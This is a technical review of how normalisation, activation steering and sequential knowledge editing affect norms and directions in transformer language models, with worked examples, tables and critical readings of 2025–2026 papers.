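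| Change to the weights | Share of the squared change that RMSNorm removes |
|---|---|
| Multiply every weight by the same factor | 100% |
| Add the same amount to every weight's size | About 64% |
| Give every weight in a row the same size, keeping its sign | About 36% |
| Flip 1% of the signs | About 1% |
| Add independent random noise | Close to 0 |

The first and last rows are for a single matrix followed directly by RMSNorm. RMSNorm removes slightly less of the effect of random noise, which mostly alters the sizes of weights, than of the effect of flipped signs. So the theorem does not establish that signs matter more than sizes in general.

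### What happens in deeper networks?

If each layer multiplied the ratio by 2.75, it would exceed 400 after six layers. Lei tested this and found that the ratio fell with depth:

| Network | Ratio after one layer | Ratio after six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no residual connection | 3.59 | 3.07 |
| Random weights, with a residual connection | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Trained TinyLlama weights, with ReLU | 3.49 | 2.97 |

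The network with a residual connection is closest to a real transformer in structure, and it had by far the smallest ratio. The ratio was 1.36 in squared length, which means that flipping signs turns the stream only about 17% further than changing sizes does. Lei attributes the small ratio to the unchanged part of the stream, which dilutes both edits. Another reason is that RMSNorm cancels any lengthening of the block's output only when there is no residual connection. When the output is added to the stream, lengthening it usually turns the stream, so much of the change in sizes that RMSNorm would otherwise remove gets through.

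### Outlier coordinates

The theorem assumes that no coordinate of the input is much larger than the others. This assumption fails in trained models, most severely at tokens with massive activations. Flipping the sign of a weight w that multiplies a coordinate x changes the neuron's input by 2wx, so the squared effect is proportional to x². In a stream with 2,048 coordinates, a coordinate that holds 1% of the squared norm has about 20 times the average share, so flipping a weight that multiplies it should do about 20 times the usual damage.

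Lei tested this on TinyLlama by flipping 5% of the signs in different columns of its weight matrices. Each column multiplies one input coordinate, and the "outlier" columns were the 5% whose coordinates had the largest average size in layer 12.

| Columns with flipped signs | Signs flipped | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.38 |
| All except outliers | About 46 million | 41.1 |
| All | About 49 million | 979 |
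| Outliers only | About 2.4 million | 41,727 |

In the same runs, editing the outlier columns raised perplexity 1,265 times as much as editing all the others together, but raised loss only 5 times as much. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so it greatly exaggerates differences between badly damaged models. A perplexity of 41,727 is worse than TinyLlama would get by treating all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely, so the edit had already destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

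A fairer test flips the same number of signs in each group. With 2.4 million flips, the median perplexity was 26.1 for outlier columns and 7.62 for the others, and the loss rose about 38 times as much for the outliers. With a tenth as many flips or fewer, it rose about 10 times as much, until the effect became too small to measure. Lei had predicted a ratio of 7 to 10 from the measured sizes of the outlier coordinates. Another test reversed whole columns one at a time, and the damage closely followed the squared size of the coordinate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over 17 columns.

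These results support the claim that outlier coordinates make some weights much more sensitive than others, but the exact figures are less reliable. The paper reports about 2.4 million flips in outlier columns for both the original test and the fairer one, yet perplexity was 41,727 in the original and 26.1 in the fairer test. The paper does not explain the difference.

The tests also leave the original question open, because they compare flipped signs in one set of columns with flipped signs in another and include no matching change in the sizes of the weights. Lei conjectures that outliers make flipped signs even more damaging relative to changes in size.

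### Models with ternary weights

Lei wanted to explain why some language models work with ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. BitNet b1.58 is the best-known design of this kind. Ternary weights keep the signs but almost none of the information about size, so models that use them should still work if signs carry most of the important information.

The analysis covers a simpler scheme without zeros, in which each weight keeps its sign and takes the average size of the weights in its row. For random Gaussian weights, the squared cosine similarity between a matrix's original output and its new one is 2/π (about 0.64), or an angle of 37 degrees. In samples from five models, the squared cosine similarity between rows of weights and their signs averaged 0.61 to 0.63, so trained weights seem close enough to Gaussian for this to be a reasonable estimate.

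RMSNorm provides limited protection because it removes only about 36% of the squared error. Randomly flipping about 9% of the signs, which makes a change of equal Frobenius norm, would leave 1.43 times as much squared error. Keeping the signs is therefore better than randomly losing some of them, but by much less than a factor of 2.75.

A 37-degree turn in a matrix's output is also a large error, and geometry alone does not explain how a model could tolerate it in every layer. BitNet models train with the restriction in place, so their weights can adapt to it. This adaptation may explain more of their success than any cancellation by RMSNorm.

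## Does steering fail because it changes the norm?

Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, which changes the stream's norm as well as its direction. A vector that is too short barely changes the model's behaviour, and one that is too long can make the text incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people still find a workable strength by ad hoc tuning. Several groups blame the incoherence on the change of norm, and rotate the stream instead so that its norm stays fixed. In the most controlled test of this idea, concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment do seem to lie in the stream's direction, but strong steering does less damage when the norm is allowed to rise than when it is held fixed.

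### What adding a vector does

Suppose the stream has norm r, and the steering vector has length a and lies at right angles to it. The two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so

angle turned = arctan(a/r)

new norm = √(r² + a²)

| Norm of the stream (r) | Length of the vector (a) | Turn | New norm | Increase in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 14.0° | 20.6 | 3% |
| 20 | 20 | 45.0° | 28.3 | 41% |
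| 20 | 60 | 71.6° | 63.2 | 216% |
| 100 | 20 | 11.3° | 102.0 | 2% |

Adding a vector of length 20 at right angles to a residual stream of norm 20 turns the stream by 45 degrees, but adding it to a stream of norm 100 turns it by only 11. Both norms could occur in the same model, since the norm in GPT2-XL grows almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. A steering coefficient that disrupts an early layer may therefore do very little in a late one.

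When steering turns an activation by an angle θ, its norm also rises from r to r/cos θ. This increase is slow for small θ and becomes rapid as θ grows.

Real steering vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular to the stream. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) points out that the change in norm therefore depends on the angle between the two as well as on the vector's length. With r = 20 and a = 5, the norm rises to 22.9 if the cosine of that angle is 0.5 and falls to 18.0 if it is −0.5. Adding the same vector can thus increase the norm at one token and decrease it at another.

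### Scaling the coefficient to the norm

A simple way to make one coefficient mean the same thing everywhere is to multiply it by the stream's own norm:

y = x + α‖x‖s

where s is the steering direction, with length 1. If s is at right angles to x, the turn is arctan α at every layer and for every token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this formula because a fixed coefficient would be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. It tries values of α from 0 to 1, which correspond to turns of up to 45 degrees. The formula does not preserve the norm, which still grows by a factor of √(1 + α²).

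Comparisons between models need this correction too. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) argues that raw coefficients can create an apparent link between a model's size and how easy it is to steer. But the size of the distortion is uncertain. The study tested four combinations of units and another measurement choice, and none showed a significant trend.

Edits of the same size relative to the activation norm can do different amounts of damage, because some directions affect the model much more than others. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), steering against fabrication at a coefficient of −1.5 gave a perplexity of 14 with a direction taken from activations at the end of the prompt, and 276 with one taken from activations during the response. Random vectors left perplexity near its normal level. If the prompt and response vectors differed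 in length, that could explain part of the gap between them.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) avoids this problem by holding the side effect constant instead of the coefficient. It adjusts the strength of each direction until all of them change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, then compares how well they steer. It starts with the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and adjusts that difference to varying degrees for the spread within each group. The adjusted directions were better for detecting truthfulness or sentiment, but directions closer to the plain difference were better for steering, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The same held in the four cases where rotating the stream could reach the same side effect, so the advantage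 of a good direction does not depend on the norm change caused by addition.

### Additive, renormalised and spherical steering

Additive steering leaves the new norm as it is:

y = x + αs

Renormalised steering makes the same addition and then restores the original norm, r:

y = r (x + αs) / ‖x + αs‖

Spherical steering rotates the stream towards s. In the version that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, the user chooses the cosine similarity γ that the result should have with s:

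y = r (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here v is the direction of the part of x that is at right angles to s.

A stream x of norm 20 at right angles to the unit vector s can be written as 20v, where v is also a unit vector. Adding 15s gives 20v + 15s, which has norm 25 and a cosine of 0.6 with s. Renormalising to the original norm of 20 gives 16v + 12s, and spherical steering with γ = 0.6 gives the same vector. Renormalised and spherical steering can therefore produce identical results for one token, but they differ across tokens because a fixed addition turns short streams further than long ones, while spherical steering gives every token the same cosine.

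The vectors 20v + 15s and 16v + 12s point in the same direction, so in a pre-norm model their difference in length matters only when later layers add to them. Those additions turn the shorter vector further, so restoring the norm gives every later layer more influence over the result.

### The case for rotation

You et al. argue that normalisation makes direction the natural thing to control. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average norm at each layer differed by less than 1% between true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats activations as points on a sphere and restores the norm after steering, because norms within a layer cluster tightly at the last token of TruthfulQA prompts in the four models studied.

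The version of spherical steering that You and colleagues use moves the stream a fraction t of the way along the arc towards s. They compared it with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard additive method, and with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds vectors at selected attention heads:

| Model and method | Average multiple-choice score | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
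| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no steering | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| CAA | 40.5% | 49.7% |
| ITI | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| Spherical steering | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, no steering | 39.2% | 74.4% |
| CAA | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| ITI | 43.1% | 67.8% |
| Spherical steering | 51.6% | 77.8% |

The last column multiplies the share of written answers that were truthful by the share that were informative. Spherical steering has the highest score in every column, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm, because the method also uses a gate to decide which tokens to steer. The gate calculates tanh(−κc), where c is the stream's cosine similarity with the truthful direction and κ sets the gate's sensitivity. The method rotates the stream only when the result exceeds a threshold, so it leaves most tokens that already point towards the truthful direction unchanged.

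When You et al. removed the gate, the quality of Qwen's written answers fell sharply at steering strengths above 0.6. With the gate, it remained stable up to the maximum strength of 1. Both versions preserve the norm exactly, so the gate must have prevented the drop.

A test on Llama 3.1 8B with a more permissive threshold gave a similar result. As the strength rose from 0.4 to 1, the share of truthful answers rose from 49% to 97%, while the share of informative ones fell from 97% to 12%. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. At full strength, the rotation can turn a token's vector all the way to s, which preserves its norm but removes everything else that distinguished it from other tokens.

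Another of their experiments is better evidence for rotation, because it used no gate. It compared rotation and addition at strengths that equally reduced the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of different directions that a text's tokens occupy. Multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation. However, the two methods turn individual tokens by different amounts, which could explain the gap.

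Results from other groups are mixed. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that restoring the norm and limiting the stream's component along the steering vector cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and reduced repetition to about a third. The paper tested the two measures only together, and the limit also restricts how far steering can rotate the stream, so the improvement may not come from restoring the norm.

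*GGSS* (2026) compared rotation with addition for reducing bias in models that handle both images and text, using the same gate for both methods. It found no clear difference in models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. In Pixtral-12B, rotation reduced bias more and did not lower the score on a general test, which addition lowered by 6.3 points. But renormalised addition, which also preserves the norm, produced 72 unparseable responses out of 80 in that model at full strength.

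### Do concepts lie in the direction or the norm?

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the assumptions behind rotation separately. They used the seven models whose norms appear in the earlier table, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset they trained linear classifiers to recognise the concept from the full activation, from its direction alone or from its norm alone. These are some of the results:

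| Model and dataset | Full activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, SST-2 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, CivilComments | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, IMDB | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |

Removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. The norm alone gave an accuracy between 45% and 58%, which is close to guessing. This was true even for Gemma, whose norms vary far more between texts than the other models' do.

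So anyone who wants to change one of these concepts has good reason to change the direction. The norm may still matter for other things the model has to do, which the classifier experiments did not test.

### Steering at the same angle

To separate the effects of direction and norm, Aparin and Gaintseva compared steering methods that turn the stream to the same angle but leave it with different norms. They took the steering direction from the average difference between the positive and negative examples in 256 pairs. They steered every token at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. They measured the intended effect on each dataset, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

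Ordinary addition gives each token a different cosine with s, so they also calculated a separate coefficient for each token. If c is the token's original cosine, adding αs gives a component of rc + α along s and leaves r√(1 − c²) at right angles to it. For the new cosine to be γ, the ratio of these two parts has to be γ/√(1 − γ²), so

α = r (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For the stream in the earlier example, with r = 20 and c = 0, a target of γ = 0.6 gives α = 15, as before. This matched addition turns each token to the same direction as spherical steering but does not restore its norm. If the token starts at right angles to s, its norm grows by 5% for γ = 0.3, by 15% for γ = 0.5 and by 40% for γ = 0.7.

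At low values of γ the two methods performed similarly. At high values, spherical steering had much higher perplexity and lost more accuracy on MMLU. Aparin and Gaintseva then varied the norm directly, by multiplying the result of spherical steering by a factor β. The table gives the average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

| Target cosine γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (norm preserved) | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
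|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, a norm 20% above the original gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 folds (separate splits of the data). Preserving the norm gave a perplexity 1.8 times as high. At γ = 0.5, the largest norm was best in 62 folds. (Seven models, four datasets and two folds would make 56, and the paper does not explain the count of 70.) Preserving or reducing the norm was slightly better only at γ = 0.1. The choice of β changed the intended effect by at most 2.5 percentage points.

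These results count against strict norm preservation, but they don't show that the norm is the main cause of incoherence. With the larger norm, perplexity is still 83.5 times its normal level, so the model remains badly damaged. The corresponding increase in loss falls from about 5.0 to 4.4, a reduction of only about 12%, and the reduction is about the same at γ = 0.5. Rotating the residual stream less helps far more. With the norm preserved, lowering γ from 0.7 to 0.5 cuts perplexity 19-fold and raises the average gain on the intended task from 3.5 to 6.7 points.

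People would probably avoid the settings where a larger norm helps most. *CircuitSteer* (2026) excludes settings that raise perplexity to more than 1.5 times the normal level. By that standard even γ = 0.3 is too strong, though the paper may calculate perplexity differently. At γ = 0.3, the choice of norm made almost no difference.

A second set of comparisons fits the pattern less well. Aparin and Gaintseva also tested methods that use one fixed strength for all tokens, chosen so that the average cosine matched the target. With these methods, restoring the norm after addition changed perplexity very little at most strengths. Their forum summary, also called *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, describes renormalisation as making generation worse, but the paper reports similar results with and without it.

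This is hard to reconcile with the large gap between matched addition and spherical steering, because both comparisons remove the change in norm and keep the direction the same. The discrepancy may arise because a fixed addition rotates some tokens' activations much less than others. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's norm can be enormous, so a fixed addition barely rotates its activation, while methods that set the cosine for each token rotate it as far as the rest. Later layers may depend on that token as an attention sink.

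Rotating every token by the same angle also gave much higher perplexity at high strengths than renormalised addition did. Both methods preserve the norm, so how the rotation is distributed across tokens must matter.

The experiments also cover only one layer per model, one way of finding the steering direction and one random seed. At high steering strengths, the largest norm tested worked best, so the optimum could be higher.

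### Why might a longer stream help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm determines how much information a token's vector can carry. Under strong steering, the vector has to hold both the added concept and the original context. In the earlier example, spherical steering reduces the original part of the stream from 20v to 16v to fit 12s, while addition keeps all of it. At γ = 0.7, spherical steering leaves 71% of the original part. Multiplying the norm by 1.2 raises that to 86%, and multiplying it by 1.4 would restore it completely.

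Normalisation rules out the most literal version of this hypothesis, that a larger residual-stream norm gives the next sublayer more information, because changing β does not change that sublayer's normalised input. If a larger norm helps, it must be because later sublayers' outputs are smaller relative to the stream.

There are at least two reasons why this could help. The original context may need to stay large relative to later writes, which is close to what Aparin and Gaintseva propose. Or the later layers may respond badly to a heavily rotated input, in which case a longer stream dilutes their harmful writes. Several experiments could help to decide between these explanations:

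- Replace the later layers' writes with writes saved from an unsteered run. If the benefit comes from diluting harmful writes, a longer norm should stop helping. If it comes from protecting the original context, it should still help.
- Test larger values of β. If the original context needs its full length back, the best value should be near 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.15 for γ = 0.5 and 1.40 for γ = 0.7. The existing results are compatible with this, but the four values tested are too few to locate an optimum.
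- Compare texts in which the model needs little context with texts in which it needs a lot. The capacity hypothesis predicts a larger benefit for the second group.

Steering at different depths would test the role of later writes. The benefit should shrink as the edit moves towards the end of the model, and the norm should have no effect just before the final normalisation.

An edit can also change an activation's norm without pushing it outside the usual range. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the norms of generated tokens have a standard deviation of about 13% of the mean, so a 20% increase would put a token of average norm roughly one and a half standard deviations above the mean.

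### Limiting the side effects of rotation

Vectors with the same norm and the same cosine with the steering direction can do different amounts of damage. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both quantities fixed and rotated only the component perpendicular to the steering direction, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average. It rose by 15% to 21% when they rotated the component in random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they rotated it in the directions along which activations normally vary the most. These averages come from only a few combinations of model and dataset.

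Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use this freedom to look for the least harmful result. Their method, COAST, treats the old activation h and the new one x as vectors of length 1, and chooses the x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

subject to x having length 1 and the chosen cosine with s. The matrix Σ gives the cost of moving in each direction. They estimate it from activations on ordinary text, so directions that the model uses often or strongly cost more.

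Suppose s = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the target cosine is 0.6. Plain rotation gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If a change in the second coordinate is penalized ten times as heavily as the same change in the third, then (0.6, 0.73, 0.32) is a better choice. It has the same norm and the same cosine with s, but less than half the penalty in the other two coordinates. Nguyen and colleagues prove that plain rotation is the best choice when all directions are penalized equally, or when all directions at right angles to s are. In other cases, the method's success depends on whether Σ reflects how much changes in each direction disrupt the model.

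Another method, Angular Steering (2025), rotates only the part of the stream that lies in a fixed two-dimensional plane. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged but can make steering weak. If the part in the plane is a tenth as long as the whole stream, even reversing it turns the stream by only 11.5 degrees. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared ways to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. It found that Angular Steering raised honesty by an average of only 2.2 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset. Larger angles did not reliably increase the effect.

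Steering several traits at once also causes problems because their vectors can overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.46 between the directions for a casual tone and an empathetic one, and −0.45 between those for a concise tone and an expert one. If each vector has length 1, the first pair adds up to a vector of length 1.71 and the second to one of length 1.05, so the same two coefficients produce a much stronger edit for the first pair. *ORBIT* rotates the stream in orthogonal subspaces so that steering one trait interferes less with the others.

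## Why do repeated weight edits inflate norms, and does holding them down help?

Unlike steering, sequential editing makes permanent changes, often thousands of them, to the same few matrices. The Frobenius norms of those matrices grow, and after enough edits the model can lose both the edited facts and its general abilities. Two research groups have restrained this growth to test whether it causes the damage. Their models withstand many more edits, but some still fail, and the methods restrain more than the norm, so they don't isolate its effect.

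### How a locate-and-edit update works

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Preteepamornkul et al., 2025) gives the example of making a model complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". The edit changes W, the down-projection matrix of an MLP at a layer chosen in advance. At the last token of the subject, "Malaysia", W receives an input vector k, called the key, and outputs the old value, Wk, which the MLP writes to the residual stream.

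The method first looks for a new value. It keeps the weights fixed, adds a correction to the old value, and adjusts the correction by gradient descent until the model answers "Singapore". It does this with several random prefixes in front of the question, so that the answer does not depend on one context. It then changes W so that the key produces the new value. In the simplest version, the change is

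ΔW = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The update is a rank-one matrix, so its output is always a multiple of a single vector, here v_new − v_old. For example, if the original matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the key is (2, 0), the old value is (6, 0). If the new value is (8, 6), the edited matrix has rows (4, 0) and (3, 4). The input (0, 1) is at right angles to the key, so its output is still (0, 4). The input (1, 1) overlaps with the key, so its output changes from (3, 4) to (4, 7).

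The full formula also uses the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. This shifts the update towards inputs that rarely occur, so the edit affects how the model handles other text as little as possible.

Three methods appear in most comparisons. ROME edits one fact at a time in one layer and requires the key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers and can insert many facts at once. It accepts small errors, choosing the new matrix Ŵ to minimise

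λ Σ ‖Ŵk₀ − W₀k₀‖² + Σ ‖Ŵk − v_new‖²

where W₀ is the matrix before the edit. The first sum covers keys k₀ whose outputs should stay the same, and the second covers the facts to insert. AlphaEdit adds a projection to MEMIT that removes most of the update's effect on the keys in the first sum.

### How much do edited matrices grow?

In each run, Gupta and colleagues edited 10,000 facts into Llama 3 8B through 100 successive updates of 100 facts each. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. MEMIT increased the norm of the edited matrices to more than 10 times its original value. AlphaEdit roughly doubled it, according to an earlier version of the work, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025). The norm rose at every update, while the matrices in other layers stayed the same.

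Other kinds of training also increase norms. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of Llama 2 7B further trained on Python code or programming questions. The norms of the attention and MLP matrices had all increased without harming the model. Gupta and colleagues think the growth was harmless because the matrices grew together, whereas editing enlarges a few and leaves the rest unchanged.

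The norm of the weights is likely to grow somewhat whenever updates accumulate. If the updates were unrelated and fixed in size, the norm would grow roughly with the square root of their number, as it does with random writes to the residual stream. To explain faster growth, we need a reason for later updates to be larger.

### Edited layers in the residual stream

An MLP with a larger down-projection matrix usually adds a larger vector to the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues measured this effect by running Llama 3 8B on 30,000 Wikipedia examples before and after editing. They recorded the norms of the 65 vectors that sum to the final residual stream (the embedding and the outputs of 32 attention and 32 MLP sublayers). The edited layers supplied less than 4% of the summed norms before editing and 85% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. Layer 8's share alone rose from about 1% to almost 40% under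 MEMIT and to 7% under AlphaEdit.

Normalisation does not cancel this change, because an oversized write also shifts the residual stream's direction towards its own, and rescaling the stream leaves that direction in place. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the edited layers crowd out information from the rest of the model that is needed for other tasks. In the earlier version of their paper, they call this "importance hacking" and suggest that it also helps the edits succeed, because the edited layers can override the others.

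The percentages measure only the lengths of the writes, so two long writes that point in opposite directions would both count in full, even though they cancel in the stream. Still, the shift from 4% to 85% is too large to dismiss. It means that the edited writes grew more than 130-fold relative to all the others, although the matrices grew only a little more than 10-fold. The difference may arise because edits to many facts enlarge the same parts of the matrix, which ordinary text also uses, or because the writes of unedited layers became shorter.

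### Why does the stream get shorter in GPT2-XL?

In GPT2-XL, editing instead lowered the norm of the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to make 2,000 edits at layer 17, then ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model. The norm was unchanged up to layer 17 but fell increasingly below its original level in later layers. At layer 40 it was almost half what it had been before editing.

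This can be consistent with the growing writes in Llama 3 8B, because one experiment measured the whole stream and the other measured its separate parts. At the usual rate of 1.045 per layer, GPT2-XL's stream grows about 2.75-fold between layers 17 and 40. If editing halves the norm at layer 40, the stream grows only about 1.4-fold. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that writes from the edited layers get longer while those from later layers get shorter, which could cause this slower growth.

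This explanation is still incomplete. If layer 17's write had become large enough to dominate the stream, the stream's norm should have jumped at that layer, unless the write pointed largely against the stream. Gupta and colleagues report no jump. The studies also used different models, editing methods and numbers of edits. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure both the stream and each write in the same edited model.

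In the same study, Gupta and colleagues tested whether editing had moved the activations to a different region. They trained linear classifiers to tell apart the streams at any two layers of the unedited model. The classifiers were almost 100% accurate on that model, but after editing they often assigned a vector to the wrong layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a change in direction, but a change in norm could produce the same result. The unedited stream is about twice as long at layer 40 as at layer 24, so a classifier could mistake a vector that lost half its norm for one from a much earlier layer. The paper does not mention rescaling the vectors to equal length, which would have separated the two explanations.

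### The feedback loop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why later updates get larger. They start with the squared norm of the edited matrix:

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

The term ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Let δ be the change in value, v_new − v_old. For the rank-one update, ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is δ · v_old / ‖k‖², and ‖ΔW‖² is ‖δ‖² / ‖k‖². Adding them gives

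change in ‖W‖² = (2δ · v_old + ‖δ‖²) / ‖k‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix therefore grows exactly when the new value is longer than the old one. The earlier example had a squared matrix norm of 25, an old value of norm 6 and a key of norm 2. Here is what different new values would do:

| New value | Norm of the new value | Change in squared matrix norm | New squared matrix norm |
|---|---|---|---|
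| (8, 6) | 10 | (100 − 36)/4 = 16 | 41 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | (36 − 36)/4 = 0 | 25 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (4 − 36)/4 = −8 | 17 |

The second edit turns the value by 90 degrees without changing the matrix's norm. Only the length of the new value affects the growth.

Old values get longer as the matrix's norm grows, since they are outputs of that matrix. Liu and colleagues found that new values get longer too. The average squared lengths of both rose almost linearly with ‖W‖², more steeply for new values. The gap between new and old values therefore widens as the norm grows, while the norms of the keys barely change, so each edit adds more to the matrix than the last.

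Suppose, for example, that ‖k‖² is 4 and that for every increase of 1 in ‖W‖², the squared norm of the old value rises by 0.100 and that of the new value by 0.108. Dividing the difference of 0.008 by 4 gives 0.002, so each edit increases ‖W‖² by 0.2%, ignoring constant terms. The matrix's norm is then 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 20 times after 3,000. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with MEMIT, the logarithm of the norm did rise almost linearly with the number of edits, in both Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

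The formula is exact only for the simplest update. If the update also uses the statistics of ordinary text, the formula holds for a reweighted version of the matrix. MEMIT, which compromises between old and new facts, and AlphaEdit, which uses a projection, depart from it further. Liu and colleagues also measured how matrix size relates to the new values but did not derive the relation. Normalisation may explain it. If earlier edits have lengthened the residual stream vector at the subject token, a correction of the same size as before changes the vector's direction less, so gradient descent has to find a larger correction.

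Limiting the correction may not stop the loop. Suppose each correction can be at most half as long as the old value. A correction of that length, at right angles to the old value, multiplies the squared norm by 1.25 however long the old value has become, so growth can still be exponential. A fixed absolute limit would slow the growth, but the matrix could still get larger with every edit.

An experiment on the order of edits gives some further support for the loop. Liu and colleagues sorted 4,000 facts by the size of the write that MEMIT needed for each in the unedited model. After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits, the overall score was 83 when they started with the smallest writes and 55 when they started with the largest. This fits the loop, since writing long values first enlarges the matrix early. However, the two runs had edited different facts by then, and facts that need large writes may be harder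 to edit for other reasons.

### Penalising changes to the matrix

Norms could grow alongside the damage without causing it, because both increase with the number of edits. A more direct test is to restrain the norm and see whether the damage goes away. Gupta and colleagues did this by adding a third term to MEMIT's objective:

λₙ ‖Ŵ − W₀‖²

The "norm constraint" penalises any change to the matrix, including an orthogonal edit, which rotates the matrix without changing its norm. An improvement could therefore come from making smaller changes in general rather than from keeping the norm down.

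They combined it with early stopping, which ends the search for a new value as soon as the target word is the most probable next word after every prefix. Without early stopping, Llama 3 8B gave edited facts an average probability of 79%, compared with 49% for facts it had learned in training. With early stopping, the figure fell to 41%. The combination of the two is called ENCORE in the earlier version of the paper. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits:

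| Method | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts preserved | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 373 |
| MEMIT, early stopping | 74.4% | 66.3% | 50.8% | 467 |
| MEMIT, norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 367 |
| MEMIT, both | 87.5% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 536 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% | 466 |
| AlphaEdit without its norm penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 561 |

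The first three measures count how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so plain MEMIT's scores of about 50% are no better than guessing. "Neighbouring facts" are facts about similar subjects that the edits should leave alone. The norm penalty increased edit success by 36 percentage points but did not improve fluency, which rose only when the researchers also used early stopping. Early stopping also restrains the norm. With early stopping alone, the norms of the edited layers still grew about threefold, but this was much less than under plain MEMIT.

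The results for general abilities are also mixed. Gupta and colleagues tested the models on six tasks with 100 questions each. Llama 3 8B kept roughly its original performance through 10,000 edits when they used both measures. With the norm penalty alone, Llama 3 8B did worse than with AlphaEdit, while Llama 2 7B did better. These results suggest that norm growth contributes to the damage and that overconfident edits are a separate cause.

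AlphaEdit already includes a norm penalty. With the penalty removed, Llama 3 8B produced an endless series of exclamation marks, and the norm became too large for the software to represent after about 300 edits. This failure may not show that controlling norms helps, because the penalty also adds a multiple of the identity to a matrix that AlphaEdit has to invert. Without that addition, the inversion may be numerically unstable, which could produce enormous updates even if ordinary norm growth were harmless.

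The penalty does not help every method. The earlier version of the paper tested it on EMMET, a form of ROME that edits facts in batches. On Llama 2 7B, the penalty strength that was best for editing still lowered the overall editing score from 76.3 to 74.1, and it worsened general performance. A stronger penalty left general performance about the same as with no penalty, but lowered the editing score to 72.6. A sufficiently strong penalty would protect the model completely, but only by preventing any edits.

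### Fixing the length of each new value

Liu and colleagues restrain the norm at an earlier step. Their method, Norm-Anchor Scaling, keeps the direction of each new value but gives it a fixed length τ before the update:

v_new ← τ · v_new / ‖v_new‖

τ is the typical length of new values in 1,000 trial edits to the unedited model, about 5.3 for Llama 3 8B and 63 for GPT-J. The change in the squared matrix norm becomes (τ² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖². In the earlier example, with τ = 6, the first edit does not change the norm. If the matrix later grows until an old value has length 8, the next edit reduces the squared matrix norm by (64 − 36)/4 = 7. Edits now shrink the norm when old values are longer than τ and increase it when they are shorter, so it settles near the level at which old values have length τ on average.

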